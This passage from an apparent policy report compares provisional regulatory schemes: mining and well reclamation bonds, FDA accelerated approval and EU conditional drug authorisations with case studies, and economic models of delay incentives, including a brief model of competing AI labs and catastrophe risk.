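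The requirement worked partly by removing firms. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), a summary of the study, notes that violations fell noticeably among small drillers but not among large ones, and that the operators with the worst records left. Many of their better sites continued under new owners. Among the smallest 60% of firms, 12.8% of high-quality leases changed hands in the year of the rule, compared with 3.9% in adjacent years. This makes the objection about cash less worrying for Texas, since most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better records. Some of the operators that left may still have been careful but unable to meet a surety's terms.

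### Returning a coal bond in instalments

The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977, the main US federal law on restoring land after coal mining, lets regulators return a company's bond in three phases as the company repairs the land. The original bond must be large enough for the regulator to carry out the reclamation plan itself if the company fails.

In the first phase, the company fills in the pit, regrades the land and controls its drainage, and the regulator can then release 60% of the bond for that area. The regulator can make a second release once the company has established vegetation, but it must keep enough to pay somebody else to replant, and it cannot make this release while the site is sending too much sediment into nearby streams. The regulator holds the rest until the company has completed the plan and its period of responsibility has ended. That period lasts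 at least five years from the last seeding, or ten in dry regions, where plants take longer to establish.

For a $10 million bond, the company might recover $6 million after regrading, $2.5 million after planting and $1.5 million at the end. The first share comes from the law, and the other two are illustrative. The company must apply for each release and advertise the application locally, and people affected can object. The regulator inspects the site before it decides. If the company never applies or cannot show that the work is adequate, the regulator keeps the money. In the American trade system, by contrast, if customs misses a deadline, the bill is settled at the rate already paid.

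Releasing a bond in stages gives a company a reason to finish each part of the work and frees cash for the next. It works less well for damage that appears late. Acid water can start draining from a mine after the company has recovered most of its bond, and treating it may take decades. A regulator can increase a bond when it expects higher costs, but by then the company may be unable to pay.

### Self-bonds in the coal bankruptcies

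Coal regulators could accept a self-bond from a company with a record of solvency and strong enough accounts. This saved large producers the cost of premiums and collateral. The arrangement depended on the company staying financially healthy. In 2015 and 2016, three of the largest American producers, all heavily indebted, went bankrupt as coal prices fell. All three had large self-bonds in Wyoming, and the state had to negotiate over them in bankruptcy court.

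| Company | Bankruptcy filing | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Priority claim that Wyoming accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha Natural Resources | August 2015 | about $411 million | $61 million |
| Arch Coal | January 2016 | about $486 million | $75 million |
| Peabody Energy | April 2016 | about $728 million | $127 million |

The claims gave the state high priority among creditors, but they amounted to only about 16% of the self-bonds. Alpha's case shows why reviewing a company's finances was not enough. In May 2015 Wyoming told Alpha that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and had 90 days to find other security. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. A company that fails the financial test is unlikely to find a surety willing to guarantee hundreds of millions of dollars of its obligations. Closing the mines for lack of a bond would have cut off the income that was paying for reclamation.

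Arch and Peabody replaced their Wyoming self-bonds with outside security when they emerged from bankruptcy, and the company that took over Alpha's Wyoming mines did the same. If the mines had closed instead, the state would have had little to draw on beyond those claims. In August 2016 the federal Office of Surface Mining advised states to stop accepting new self-bonds until the coal market recovered, but it withdrew the advice the following year. In 2018 the Government Accountability Office recommended that Congress consider ending self-bonding.

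Outside guarantees are safer, but companies in one industry tend to fail together, so a surety with many coal or oil clients may receive many claims at once. The Texas Observer's *Dying Oil Companies' Parting Gift* describes a wave of abandoned wells in Texas after oil prices slumped and the pandemic cut demand.

### Bonds that are too small

Most bonds for oil and gas wells are too small to pay for the clean-up. When production ends, the operator has to plug the well because methane and contaminated water may otherwise escape. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), a summary by the National Bureau of Economic Research, puts typical plugging costs at $20,000 to $180,000 a well and estimates that the United States has 2.1 million abandoned and unplugged wells.

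Texas lets an operator with 100 or more wells meet the bonding requirement with a single $250,000 bond, or $2,500 a well at most. In 2024 the state spent $34 million plugging a little over 1,000 orphaned wells, whose owners had disappeared or gone bankrupt, according to The Texas Tribune's *A Republican effort to set deadlines to plug orphan wells in Texas* (2025). That is more than $30,000 a well. McFarland noted in *RRC Sunset Review Part III* that the legislature had last revised the bond amounts in 1991. A very small operator could need a $25,000 bond, which might nearly cover the cost of plugging one cheap well. The fixed amounts therefore burden the smallest operators much more, which probably helps explain why Boomhower found such large effects among them.

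The Texas Tribune (2025) reported that nearly 8,900 Texas wells had no established owner in May 2025. Some predate the 2002 bond requirement, but the total still shows how far the bonds fall short of paying for the problem.

Operators can also avoid the cost of plugging a well by selling it first. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (2026), tracked hundreds of thousands of wells in California, Colorado, Pennsylvania and Texas from 1992 to 2023. About 8% of wells changed operators in a typical year, and low-revenue wells were especially likely to go to low-revenue firms. Non-producing wells that had changed hands were 5 percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later than those that had not. Wells sold to small firms were more likely to keep producing, perhaps because small firms can sometimes run old wells more cheaply. But total production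 from transferred wells was similar to that of other wells, so this benefit seems modest compared with the problem of unplugged wells. A bond sized for the seller offers little protection if the buyer can replace it with a smaller one.

Mines have had the same problem on a larger scale. In 1992 the owner of the Summitville gold mine in Colorado went bankrupt and left behind water contaminated with acid, metals and cyanide. The state held a bond of less than $10 million, and the clean-up has cost more than $150 million. The original bond was meant to pay for restoring the land, but most of the cost came from treating the water.

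### Federal rules in 2026

Federal bonds for wells on public land fell far short of cleanup costs after their minimum amounts stayed fixed for decades. Until 2024 the minimums were $10,000 for a single lease, set in 1960, and $25,000 for all of an operator's leases in a state, set in 1951. The Government Accountability Office calculated in 2019 that the bonds averaged $2,122 a well, while reclamation cost from about $20,000 to $145,000 a well. In 2024 the Bureau of Land Management, which oversees drilling on federal land, raised the minimums to $150,000 for a lease and $500,000 for a state and stopped accepting nationwide bonds.

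On 22 June 2026 the Interior Department, which oversees the Bureau, proposed lowering the requirements again (*DOI targets Biden-era oil and gas bonding rule in new proposal*, World Oil, 2026). The change is part of a wider proposal to make drilling on public land easier and cheaper. Critics cited in *Proposed rule change at BLM would make it easier, cheaper to lease* (Llanes, 2026) said it would help companies pass the cost of cleaning up old wells to taxpayers. Supporters can reasonably say that large bonds tie up money and could drive out small producers, but lower bonds do not reduce the cost of plugging a well, and they increase the share the public pays when an operator goes bankrupt.

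The Center for Western Priorities, a conservation group that opposes the change, found that 99.5% of the 15,822 public comments it counted were against the proposal (Groetzinger, 2026, *Commenters overwhelmingly oppose BLM's rollback of oil and gas rule, analysis finds*). Such counts mostly reflect which side organised a better campaign. In late August the proposal was still awaiting a final decision.

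Some states are moving in the other direction. Utah now bases the size of a company's bond on its production and the number of its wells at risk of becoming orphaned, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), from the Environmental Defense Fund, an advocacy group. Operators with many low-producing wells must post more, while lower-risk operators can keep paying lower rates. This is closer to Perrings's idea than a fixed minimum, because the amount depends on the likely cost to the public. A 2025 Texas law makes owners responsible for plugging wells that no longer serve a useful purpose, and the Railroad Commission must start enforcing the rules in September 2027. If it enforces them well, more operators will have to pay for plugging while they still have money.

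## How do conditional drug approvals work, and does the promised evidence arrive?

A drug company with a conditional approval must give the regulator better evidence, usually from another clinical trial, but it does not have to post a bond. The evidence usually arrives, but often late, and in many cases it still does not show that patients live longer or feel better.

### The American route

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States normally has to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the drug improves how patients feel, function or survive. Trials that measure survival can take years. During the AIDS epidemic many patients would have died before such trials finished, and in 1992 the FDA introduced accelerated approval for serious conditions with few good treatments.

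The company first tests whether the drug improves an early measure, or surrogate endpoint. In cancer this is often the response rate (the share of patients whose tumours shrink) or progression-free survival (the time until the disease gets worse). The measure must be "reasonably likely" to predict a real benefit, according to *Strengthening the FDA's Accelerated Approval Pathway* (Kaltenboeck, Ollendorf and Emond, 2026), a paper for a US institute that assesses the value of drugs. A measure that tracks the disease may still fail to predict whether a drug helps patients. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign, until a trial found that the drugs increased deaths.

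If the FDA approves the drug, the company can sell it at whatever price it chooses, but it must run a confirmatory trial on a timetable agreed with the agency. If the trial verifies the benefit, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one. If it does not, the FDA can withdraw the approval, but more often it asks the company to give it up. Each approval covers one use of a drug, which regulators call an indication, so a drug can lose approval for one use and keep it for others.

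An accelerated approval has no expiry date, so if the confirmatory trial runs late, the drug stays on sale until the FDA acts. American coal-mining bonds have the opposite default, with the regulator keeping the money until the company shows that it has repaired the land.

### The European route

The EU has granted conditional marketing authorisations since 2006, under *Commission Regulation (EC) No 507/2006*. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) assesses the drug, and the European Commission makes the legally binding decision. The drug's benefits must outweigh its risks on the available evidence, the company must be likely to supply fuller data in good time, and the drug must address an unmet need. The value of having the drug immediately must also outweigh the risk from the missing data. These criteria do not depend on a surrogate endpoint. *Balancing ethical norms and duties for the introduction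 of new medicines* counts 89 of these authorisations up to the end of 2023, almost half of them from the last four years.

The authorisation lists the studies the company must complete, with public due dates. It lasts one year. According to PPRI, a network that compiles information on medicine pricing and policy, the company must apply to renew it at least six months before it expires and submit an interim report. On paper this schedule is stricter than the American one, since the regulator has to review the authorisation every year. But once the company has applied, the authorisation stays valid until the Commission decides.

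The early evidence is often thin. *Conditional approval of oncology medicines in Europe (2017–2022)* (Urroz-Elizalde, Moraga-Alapont and colleagues, 2026) examined the 26 cancer drugs that received conditional authorisation in those years. Of the 28 trials behind them, 26 had no comparison group, and the median trial measured the drug's effect in about 100 patients. A trial without a comparison group can show that a drug shrinks tumours, because untreated tumours rarely shrink, but it cannot show whether patients lived longer than they would have without the drug.

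### How many approvals end in confirmation

More than half of American accelerated approvals have become regular ones, according to *30+ Years of Accelerated Approval*, which covers all 344 approvals from 1992 to 2024. Its publisher, Friends of Cancer Research, is an advocacy group that supports the system. Two studies of cancer drugs allowed several years for the trials to finish. *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) followed 90 indications that the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. The other, by Ian Liu, Edward Cliff and Aaron Kesselheim (*JAMA*, 2024), focused on 46 indications from 2013 to 2017, all with at least five years of follow-up, according to AACR's conference report *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024).

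| Approvals | Converted | Withdrawn | Still open | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All US accelerated approvals, 1992–2024 | 189 (55%) | 45 (13%) | 110 (32%) | Friends of Cancer Research |
| 90 US cancer indications, 2012–2020 | 51 (57%) | 16 (18%) | 23 (26%) | Naci and colleagues |
| 46 US cancer indications, 2013–2017 | 29 (63%) | 10 (22%) | 7 (15%) | Liu and colleagues, in AACR |
| 26 EU cancer drugs, 2017–2022 | 10 (38%) | 2 (8%) | 14 (54%) | Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues |

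The FDA granted 87 of the 110 open cases in the first row within the last five years of the period, so they are not all failures. The seven in the third row are more worrying because their trials were still running after a median of 6.3 years. Europe looks slower partly because its regulator allowed more time. Only four of the 14 European drugs with cases still open in March 2025 had passed their last deadline, based on the due dates that Urroz-Elizalde and colleagues list. For most of the 14, the last study owed concerned safety rather than whether the drug worked.

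Withdrawals for bad evidence used to be rare in Europe. By June 2016, the EU had granted 30 conditional authorisations and converted 11 to standard ones, according to EMA's *Conditional marketing authorisation*, a review of the scheme's first ten years. Companies had withdrawn two for commercial reasons, and none had ended because a drug failed its trials.

US drugs typically take three to four years to convert to full approval. That figure is slightly too low because it excludes drugs whose trials have not finished, which tend to be weaker. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* examined 102 cancer indications that the FDA had converted by August 2024. Drugs with low benefit or safety concerns at the start took longer to convert, while those that showed a high benefit in their confirmatory trials converted sooner. A late trial is therefore some evidence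 that a drug is weaker, even before the results are known. The European study, which allowed for unfinished cases, put the median time to conversion or withdrawal at 4.46 years.

### What conversion proves

Conversion does not always mean that patients live longer. Hayes (2024), in *Study: Accelerated approvals leave lingering uncertainty*, reports that of Liu's 29 converted indications, seven showed gains in both survival and quality of life, seven in survival only, and six in quality of life only. The FDA converted the other nine without evidence of either. So 20 of the original 46 indications, or 43%, had shown a benefit in survival or quality of life.

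Naci and colleagues counted only survival and found a benefit in 27 of their 90 indications, or 30%. Liu's study found a survival benefit in 14 of 46, also about 30%. The FDA converted 51 of Naci's indications to regular approval, but only 25 of those had shown longer survival.

One reason is that confirmatory trials often use another surrogate. *Spending by the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services* covers 38 drugs that received accelerated approval, 23 of which had confirmatory trials that relied entirely on surrogate measures. The standard for cancer drugs also seems to have loosened. In Liu's larger sample, none of the 28 conversions from 2013 to 2020 rested on response rates, which measure tumour shrinkage, but seven of the 19 from 2021 to 2023 did. A company whose drug received accelerated approval for shrinking tumours can therefore convert that approval with more data of the same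 kind.

Some of these decisions can reasonably be defended, because a drug with no proven survival benefit may still have one. When a drug looks promising, doctors often give it to patients in the comparison group once their disease worsens, which can hide a real gain in survival. In slow cancers, too few patients may die within five years to show a difference. Naci and colleagues classed 33 of their 90 indications as unknown. But the regulator gives up much of its leverage when it converts an approval, so questions still open then may stay open.

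### Late trials and the money spent meanwhile

*Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a 2022 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), the FDA's parent department, examined the 278 accelerated approvals granted up to the end of 2021. It found that 104 still had unfinished confirmatory trials, and 35 of those had passed at least one original completion date. Four had trials between five and nearly 12 years late. Medicare and Medicaid, the public insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans, spent more than $18 billion from 2018 to 2021 on the 18 drugs with overdue trials. Some of these drugs may work, but the programmes paid full price without knowing which ones did.

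Kaltenboeck and colleagues describe delays in the confirmatory testing of Folotyn, a lymphoma drug. The FDA approved it in 2009, when no confirmatory trial was under way. Doctors began to use the drug routinely, which made it harder to recruit patients for a trial, and the drug changed owners in 2019. The new trial should finish in 2030, 21 years after the approval.

Studies that regulators attach to ordinary approvals may run even later. *Approval of Cancer Drugs With Uncertain Therapeutic Value* examined companies' obligations on European and American cancer approvals as of December 2018. In Europe, companies had met every obligation on time for only one indication. The median delay there was six months for conditional authorisations and 29 months for ordinary ones. In the United States, it was zero for accelerated approvals and 17.5 months for regular ones. The samples are small, and the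 American figures include some obligations that the FDA cancelled, but the pattern is what one would expect if companies work faster when their permission depends on the result.

Tavneos, a drug for rare autoimmune diseases, is a recent example outside the accelerated route. The FDA approved it in 2021 and ordered a safety study of 300 patients. Hilzenrath (2026) reports in *The Drugs and Devices Have Been on the Market for Years* that the study had enrolled 21 by the autumn of 2025. The agency has meanwhile identified dozens of cases of liver damage that the drug possibly or probably caused.

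### Makena

In February 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, based on a trial in 463 women. Those who took the drug were less likely to give birth before 37 weeks. The early measure was the timing of the birth, and the confirmatory trial had to show that babies were healthier.

That trial took until 2019 and enrolled about 1,700 women. The drug made no detectable difference to the share of early births or to the babies' health. An FDA advisory committee narrowly favoured withdrawal that October, and a year later the agency's drug centre formally proposed it. The company contested the proposal, and the FDA did not end the approval until April 2023, four years after the results and 30 months after the formal proposal.

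Most of the women in the second trial lived in Russia and Ukraine and had a lower risk of premature birth than those in the first, so the company argued that the drug might have worked in the higher-risk American group. But the approval had helped to create this problem, because American doctors were already prescribing the drug and few pregnant women at high risk would accept a chance of getting a placebo instead.

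### Aduhelm

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug Aduhelm clears a protein called amyloid from the brain. Biogen stopped two large trials of it in 2019 because they seemed bound to fail, then argued that fuller data from one of them showed a small benefit. The FDA's advisers voted against approval. In June 2021 the agency granted accelerated approval anyway, using the reduction in amyloid as the surrogate, and three of the advisers resigned. The decision was odd because accelerated approval is meant for drugs whose effect on patients nobody has yet had time to measure, and the trials had already measured Aduhelm's.

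Biogen priced Aduhelm at $56,000 a year. The drug's confirmatory trial was due to finish in October 2026, according to Managed Healthcare Executive (2022). But Medicare agreed to pay only for patients in approved studies, which left the drug with almost no market. In January 2024 Biogen dropped Aduhelm and stopped the trial, so it never produced the evidence it owed. Medicare's decision to limit coverage had mattered more than the regulator's decision to approve the drug.

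The theory that clearing amyloid slows mental decline has somewhat more support than the drug does. Kaltenboeck and colleagues report that companies have tested eight amyloid-clearing antibodies in large trials, and two of them, Leqembi and Kisunla, showed signs of slowing decline. That record makes amyloid clearance a weak basis for approving another drug.

### Translarna

The EU authorised Translarna on 31 July 2014 for some boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. A confirmatory study missed its goal in 2015. The EMA kept renewing the authorisation and required another study, which also failed to confirm a benefit.

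In September 2023 the agency's committee recommended against renewal, and confirmed that opinion in January 2024 after the company asked for a re-examination. In May the Commission asked the committee to consider additional data, including recent publications. An EU court ruling had also led the agency to convene a new group of experts, which reset the assessment to an earlier stage. The EMA announced that the committee had again recommended against renewal because the new publications did not outweigh two failed studies. The Commission declined to renew on 28 March 2025, according to EMA's *Translarna*, 18 months after the first negative opinion and more than ten years after the authorisation.

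The drug stayed on sale throughout, and its net revenue in 2024 was $339.9 million, according to Fidelity's *European Commission Declines To Renew Marketing Authorization Of Translarna Duchenne Muscular Disorder*. Families had asked the committee to keep the drug, the only authorised treatment for the disease, and EU law still lets individual countries allow its use. It also remained available in Britain's health service, according to Duchenne UK's *European Commission decides not to renew the market authorisation of Translarna*. Yearly renewal made the regulator reconsider the drug regularly, but it didn't lead to a quick decision.

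### What patients gained by not waiting

Conditional approval has brought some very good drugs to patients early, including the first effective HIV drugs, imatinib for a form of leukaemia, and pembrolizumab, sold as Keytruda, for several cancers. Merck, which makes Keytruda, estimates that patients got it about three years sooner than they would have under ordinary approval. Kaltenboeck and colleagues cite an estimate that early access to cancer drugs had added 263,000 years of life across 911,000 patients by 2022, an average of about three and a half months each.

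In a separate estimate by Naci and colleagues, about 179,000 Medicare patients took drugs for the 90 cancer indications before the FDA had converted or withdrawn the approvals, and they gained an estimated 76,164 years of life in total. Three approvals, for melanoma and lung cancer, produced 68% of the gain, while 41 of the 90 produced none and four seem to have shortened lives. About 17% of the patients took a drug for an indication that later lost its approval, and by 2020 the share was a quarter.

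The extra cost to Medicare was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 for each year of life gained. American health economists usually regard $100,000 to $150,000 as good value. The cost per year gained was about $26,000 for melanoma and $4.5 million for breast cancer. These estimates assume that drugs without survival data did not extend life, so they may understate the benefit of some of them.

If a drug works, each month before conversion counts as a month of early access that patients would not otherwise have had, but if it doesn't, each month adds patients who pay for it and suffer its side effects. Breast cancer indications with no survival benefit took an average of 36 months to settle, compared with 16 months for those with one. Ending bad approvals sooner would therefore have saved money while preserving most of the gain for patients.

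### The reforms of December 2022

After the Aduhelm controversy, Congress passed the Food and Drug Omnibus Reform Act. According to the USC Schaeffer Center (2025), the FDA must now set the conditions for the confirmatory study before it approves a drug, and it may require the study to be under way by then. Companies must report progress every 180 days instead of once a year. The act also created a faster procedure for withdrawing approval and an internal council to coordinate decisions.

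Starting the trial early should help, because patients have less reason to join one once their own doctor can prescribe the drug. Cancer approvals converted to full approval nearly two years sooner when the trial was already running, according to FDA data in Pink Sheet's *US FDA Says Confirmatory Trials Should Start Before Accelerated Approval*. Some of that difference may exist because well-funded firms with good drugs are more likely to start early. The early-start rule can be an obstacle for small firms, which may need income from early sales to pay for the trial.

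The power is also discretionary. The statute says the FDA can require a study to be under way "as appropriate", or within a set period after approval, according to AgencyIQ's *FDA's new accelerated approval guidance offers detail on withdrawals process*. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance, *Accelerated Approval and Considerations for Determining Whether a Confirmatory Trial is Underway*, counts a trial as under way if it has a realistic completion date, shows progress towards that date and has begun to enrol patients. As of May 2026 the FDA had not published final guidance on the reformed system, according to Clinical Leader (2026). In September 2025 the agency approved Forzinity, for a disease with fewer than 150 living American patients, even though enrolment in the confirmatory trial was not due to begin until early 2026.

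Withdrawals have become faster. Companies have contested only three proposals to withdraw an accelerated approval:

- Avastin for breast cancer, which took 11 months from the proposal to the withdrawal, ending in 2011.
- Makena, which took 30 months.
- Pepaxto, a drug for multiple myeloma, which took seven months under the new procedure and left the market in February 2024.

One case under the new procedure is limited evidence, and the FDA had become stricter before the law passed. It withdrew six cancer approvals between 1999 and 2021 and 25 after that, mostly by asking companies to withdraw them. A recent example is the approval of Zepzelca for small cell lung cancer that has grown during or after chemotherapy. Attobrah (2026) reports in *FDA Withdraws Zepzelca Approval for Previously Treated Small Cell Lung Cancer* that this approval ended on 30 September 2026 after a confirmatory trial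 failed to show longer survival. Zepzelca is still approved as a maintenance treatment for the same disease.

Congress left the FDA free to decide what counts as confirmation. Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, failed its main test in the confirmatory trial. Boys who received it improved by 2.6 points on a 34-point movement scale, compared with 1.9 for those given a placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The FDA still granted regular approval for boys who could walk, partly because some secondary measures improved and families considered those gains meaningful. After several patients died of liver failure in 2025, the agency skipped its own withdrawal procedure and demanded that the company stop shipments. When parents protested, it let shipments resume for boys who could walk.

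Exondys 51, an older Duchenne drug, is still on the market with no confirmatory data ten years after its accelerated approval. HHS OIG's *How FDA Used Its Accelerated Approval Pathway Raised Concerns* reviewed 24 accelerated approvals and singled out three, which the FDA had granted despite objections from its own reviewers or advisers. Exondys 51 was one of them, and the other two drugs, Aduhelm and Makena, had already left the market when the report came out. The report recommended that the FDA define which applications must go to the new council for advice.

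### Settling the price as well as the permission

None of these procedures refunds money spent on the drug. If the FDA withdraws a drug, the company keeps what it earned, and patients cannot recover their share of the bill. Some countries have dealt with drug prices separately.

France's early-access system, introduced in 2021, comes closest to the true-up in American trade duties. A company can supply a promising drug before the state has agreed a price. The company sets its own price, collects data on the patients and pays the health insurance system a rebate each year. Once the two sides agree a normal price, they recalculate the earlier sales at that price. Suppose hospitals have bought 2,000 doses at €5,000 each, or €10 million, and the agreed price is €3,500. The same doses would have cost €7 million. If the company has already paid €1 million in rebates, it owes another €2 million.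 This protects the state against a high opening price, but the correction depends on a price negotiation that may finish before the confirmatory trial does.

England pays a reduced price during the interim period instead. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides which drugs are worth their cost to the health service, and it often has to judge cancer drugs before survival data exist. *Assessment of Coverage in England of Cancer Drugs* found that 43 of 52 indications lacked such data at the time of review. NICE can place a drug that looks promising but uncertain in the Cancer Drugs Fund if the company agrees to a confidential discount and further data collection. NICE then reviews the drug again and decides whether to recommend it for routine use. The fund has a fixed annual budget, and companies must repay any overspend in proportion to their sales. They do not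 refund the price of a drug that fails the review, since the discount is meant to reflect that risk.

The present fund dates from 2016. Its predecessor spent more than £1 billion over about five years on cancer drugs that NICE had rejected or not yet assessed, and did not require companies to produce further evidence. The 2016 version added the duty to collect data and a date for the next decision.

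In the United States, a commission that advises Congress on Medicaid recommended in 2021 that companies pay larger rebates on accelerated-approval drugs until they complete their confirmatory trials. This would give companies a financial reason to finish, which they lack while selling at full price. Kaltenboeck and colleagues object that a company could raise its list price to cover the rebate, and that small firms would have less money for the trials. They add that a firm that ran its trial honestly and on time could pay the larger rebate and still lose the drug's approval because the result was bad. Some private insurers have taken a blunter approach. Independence Blue Cross, for example, said it would not cover such drugs for their first 18 months. This avoids paying for drugs that fail, but it also denies patients the early access that accelerated approval is meant to provide.

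Another option is a contract that ties payment to how patients fare. For Zynteglo, a gene therapy for an inherited blood disorder, the manufacturer proposed five annual payments totalling $2.1 million. The institute that published Kaltenboeck's paper calculated that this would be good value if the company returned 80% of the price for patients who still needed blood transfusions. Insurers complain that such refunds are often small and hard to collect, and that a company can go bankrupt before it pays. They would rather hold back part of the price until the results are known. Small manufacturers mostly refuse, because they need the money up front to fund the studies.

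## Who gains from delay under a provisional scheme?

In general, a party stalls the final determination if it prefers the interim terms and hurries it if it expects to do better afterwards. A company that sells a drug on early evidence earns money for every month its confirmatory trial runs late, while an importer that has paid too large a deposit wants the final rate as soon as possible. Regulators and competitors also have a stake in the timing, and economists who model AI regulation disagree about whether society as a whole gains by waiting.

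### When a firm will run the study

Suppose a product earns $10 million a month and has 24 months of sales left. A decisive study costs $20 million, and its result has a 30% chance of ending sales. For simplicity, the study is instant and the firm values future income as highly as present income.

With no interim burden, the firm earns $240 million without the study and expects to earn 0.7 × $240 million − $20 million = $148 million with it, so it never runs the study. Even a firm that knew its product was safe would lose $20 million by proving it.

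If the regulator halves the firm's sales until the evidence arrives, the firm earns only $120 million if it doesn't study. Studying is still worth $148 million, because the result is instant and a good one lifts the limit, so the firm now studies.

A sales limit persuades only firms that expect to pass to run the study. If a firm privately puts the chance of failure at p, it runs the study when (1 − p) × 240 − 20 is more than 120, or when p is below about 42%. A more doubtful firm accepts half its sales for two years and skips the study, so the products most likely to fail stay untested. The regulator may not know which firms these are. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022) similarly notes that companies use private information to decide whether to sponsor a drug trial, and that a regulator who ignores their profit motive risks being exploited.

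An expiry date gets most firms that doubt their product is safe to study it anyway. Suppose a firm may sell its product without restriction for six months, after which its permission ends unless a study has shown the product is safe. On the last day, the firm can spend $20 million on the study for a chance to earn another $180 million, which is worthwhile unless the product has more than about an 89% chance of failing. The few firms that still refuse to run the study have to stop selling the product.

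With an expiry date alone, no firm studies the risk before the last day. The firm with a 30% risk expects $148 million from studying at once and $166 million from waiting. Halving sales during the six months as well reduces the value of waiting to $136 million, so the firm studies the risk at once.

| Rule until the evidence arrives | Never study | Study at once | Study on the last day | Firms that study |
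|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sales | 240 | 148 | – | None |
| Half sales | 120 | 148 | – | Risk of failure below 42% |
| Full sales for six months, then none | 60 | 148 | 166 | Risk below 89%, all on the last day |
| Half sales for six months, then none | 30 | 148 | 136 | Risk below 89%, and at once if below 50% |

The money columns give the expected earnings, in millions of dollars, of a firm with a 30% risk of failure.

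Real studies take time, which weakens the sales limit. With sales limited to half, each month of study lowers the study's expected value by $2 million, so a study longer than 14 months would not be worth running. Many confirmatory drug trials last much longer. An expiry date also has to allow for the length of the study, or it will remove good products whose makers started their studies promptly.

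The firm must also have something to gain from the result. *Regulation and responsible innovation* (Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus, 2026) models a firm that divides its resources between developing a product and looking for harm, so every dollar spent looking for harm lowers its chance of success. The regulator can act only after the product is on sale. It can fine the firm if it has proof of harm, and it may have the power to ban the product without proof.

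If the regulator lets products of unknown safety stay on sale, finding harm only exposes the firm to a fine, so the firm does not look. If the regulator bans them but sets fines that take all the profit once the harm is known, the firm still gains nothing by looking. A firm investigates only if staying silent risks a ban and disclosure leaves it some profit. The regulator therefore has a reason to let a firm keep selling a product with a manageable fault on stricter terms, since firms that expect any fault to end sales will avoid finding one.

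### What regulators have to lose

Officials who approve a harmful product may have to answer to its victims and to the legislature. If they refuse a good one, the people it would have helped usually never find out. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives if it works and kill 200 people if it proves harmful. Approving it would save lives on average unless the chance of harm is above 83%. If officials give only a tenth of the weight to lives lost through a refusal, they will refuse it whenever the chance of harm is above 33%.

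Figueroa and colleagues add that many agencies are cautious because they have a duty to consumers and give less weight to company profits. They cite the American ban on cyclamate, an artificial sweetener, as excessive given the limited evidence of harm in other countries. They consider precaution justified in the American refusal of thalidomide and the international phase-out of CFCs, the gases that damaged the ozone layer. They would allow bans without proof only when the expected harm is very large, and would limit the regulator's budget for investigations when the expected harm is small. But they concede that rules which correct the regulator's caution also remove the firm's reason to look for harm.

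Regulators are not always cautious, and an agency's bias depends on who can make themselves heard. Families of boys with Duchenne muscular dystrophy made the harm of refusing approval very visible, and American and European regulators kept weak drugs on the market for years.

A regulator may also have good reasons not to reverse an approval. In *Approval regulation and learning, with application to timing of merger control*, Ottaviani and Wickelgren (2023) study activities whose effects become known only after they begin. The regulator can later order the firm to stop, but stopping has a cost. If an activity will cost society 40 over the next ten years and stopping it costs 50, the regulator should let it continue, even though it would have blocked the activity at the start had it known the effects. If stopping it costs 20, the regulator should stop it.

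Ottaviani and Wickelgren conclude that a regulator should block an activity at the outset only if its expected effect is bad and it would be hard to reverse. When an activity is easy to reverse, it can be worth allowing even if its expected effect is somewhat negative, because the regulator learns from it and can end it.

A firm can use delay to make reversal more expensive. The US Federal Trade Commission let Facebook buy WhatsApp in 2014 and sued the company in 2020. By then Facebook had begun to integrate the two services, which made a breakup costlier. The Commission lost in November 2025, although the judge ruled against it because it had not proved a current monopoly. A provisional permission gives the holder a similar incentive to make its product hard to remove before the final determination.

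The threat of reversal may lead a firm to drop a worthwhile project if it expects to build it and then pay to dismantle it. Ottaviani and Wickelgren find that a regulator can sometimes do better by promising a lenient later review, or none. In *Regulation with Experimentation*, Loseto, Henry and Ottaviani (2022) compare liability, withdrawal and prior authorisation, and conclude that authorisation should be lenient wherever regulators use it. Their model is general, and its results depend on how well later withdrawal works.

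### Rivals and the interim period

American manufacturers can gain from a trade investigation before any final duty is imposed, because imports fall while it is under way. Competitors of a restricted firm can gain in the same way. In the example above, halving the product's sales costs its maker $5 million a month. If a rival gains $3 million of that, another year of restriction is worth up to $36 million to the rival, so it can afford to spend a good deal on lobbying, litigation and alarming research. Some of that research may be right, and competitors often understand a product's dangers better than officials do, so a reviewer has to check their evidence rather than ignore it.

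Large firms can also gain from an expensive duty to produce evidence. With the same 30% risk of failure, a product earning $1 million a month for 24 months would bring in an expected $16.8 million after the study, less than the study's $20 million cost. Its maker would abandon it, even though it is probably safe, and the customers would go elsewhere.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models three AI laboratories competing for a commercial prize. A catastrophe caused by any of them would destroy the value of all three, so each bears only part of the danger that its own speed creates. The model covers the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the main scenario, the laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If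 one rule held all three to the pace that is best for them jointly, they would take 69 months, and the chance would fall to about 4%.

If only one laboratory slows to that pace, its rivals slow part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk. An interim restriction on a single developer would therefore help its competitors and reduce risk much less than a common rule would. A common rule removes the competitors' advantage, but a national one would not bind foreign laboratories.

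The 75% figure is a judgment from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Li Gan treats it as the top of a range. The competitive prize also matters under lower estimates. Even if each laboratory still ignores the harm to the others, removing the prize closes more than 90% of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule in the main scenario. It closes 69% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%.

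### What waiting is worth

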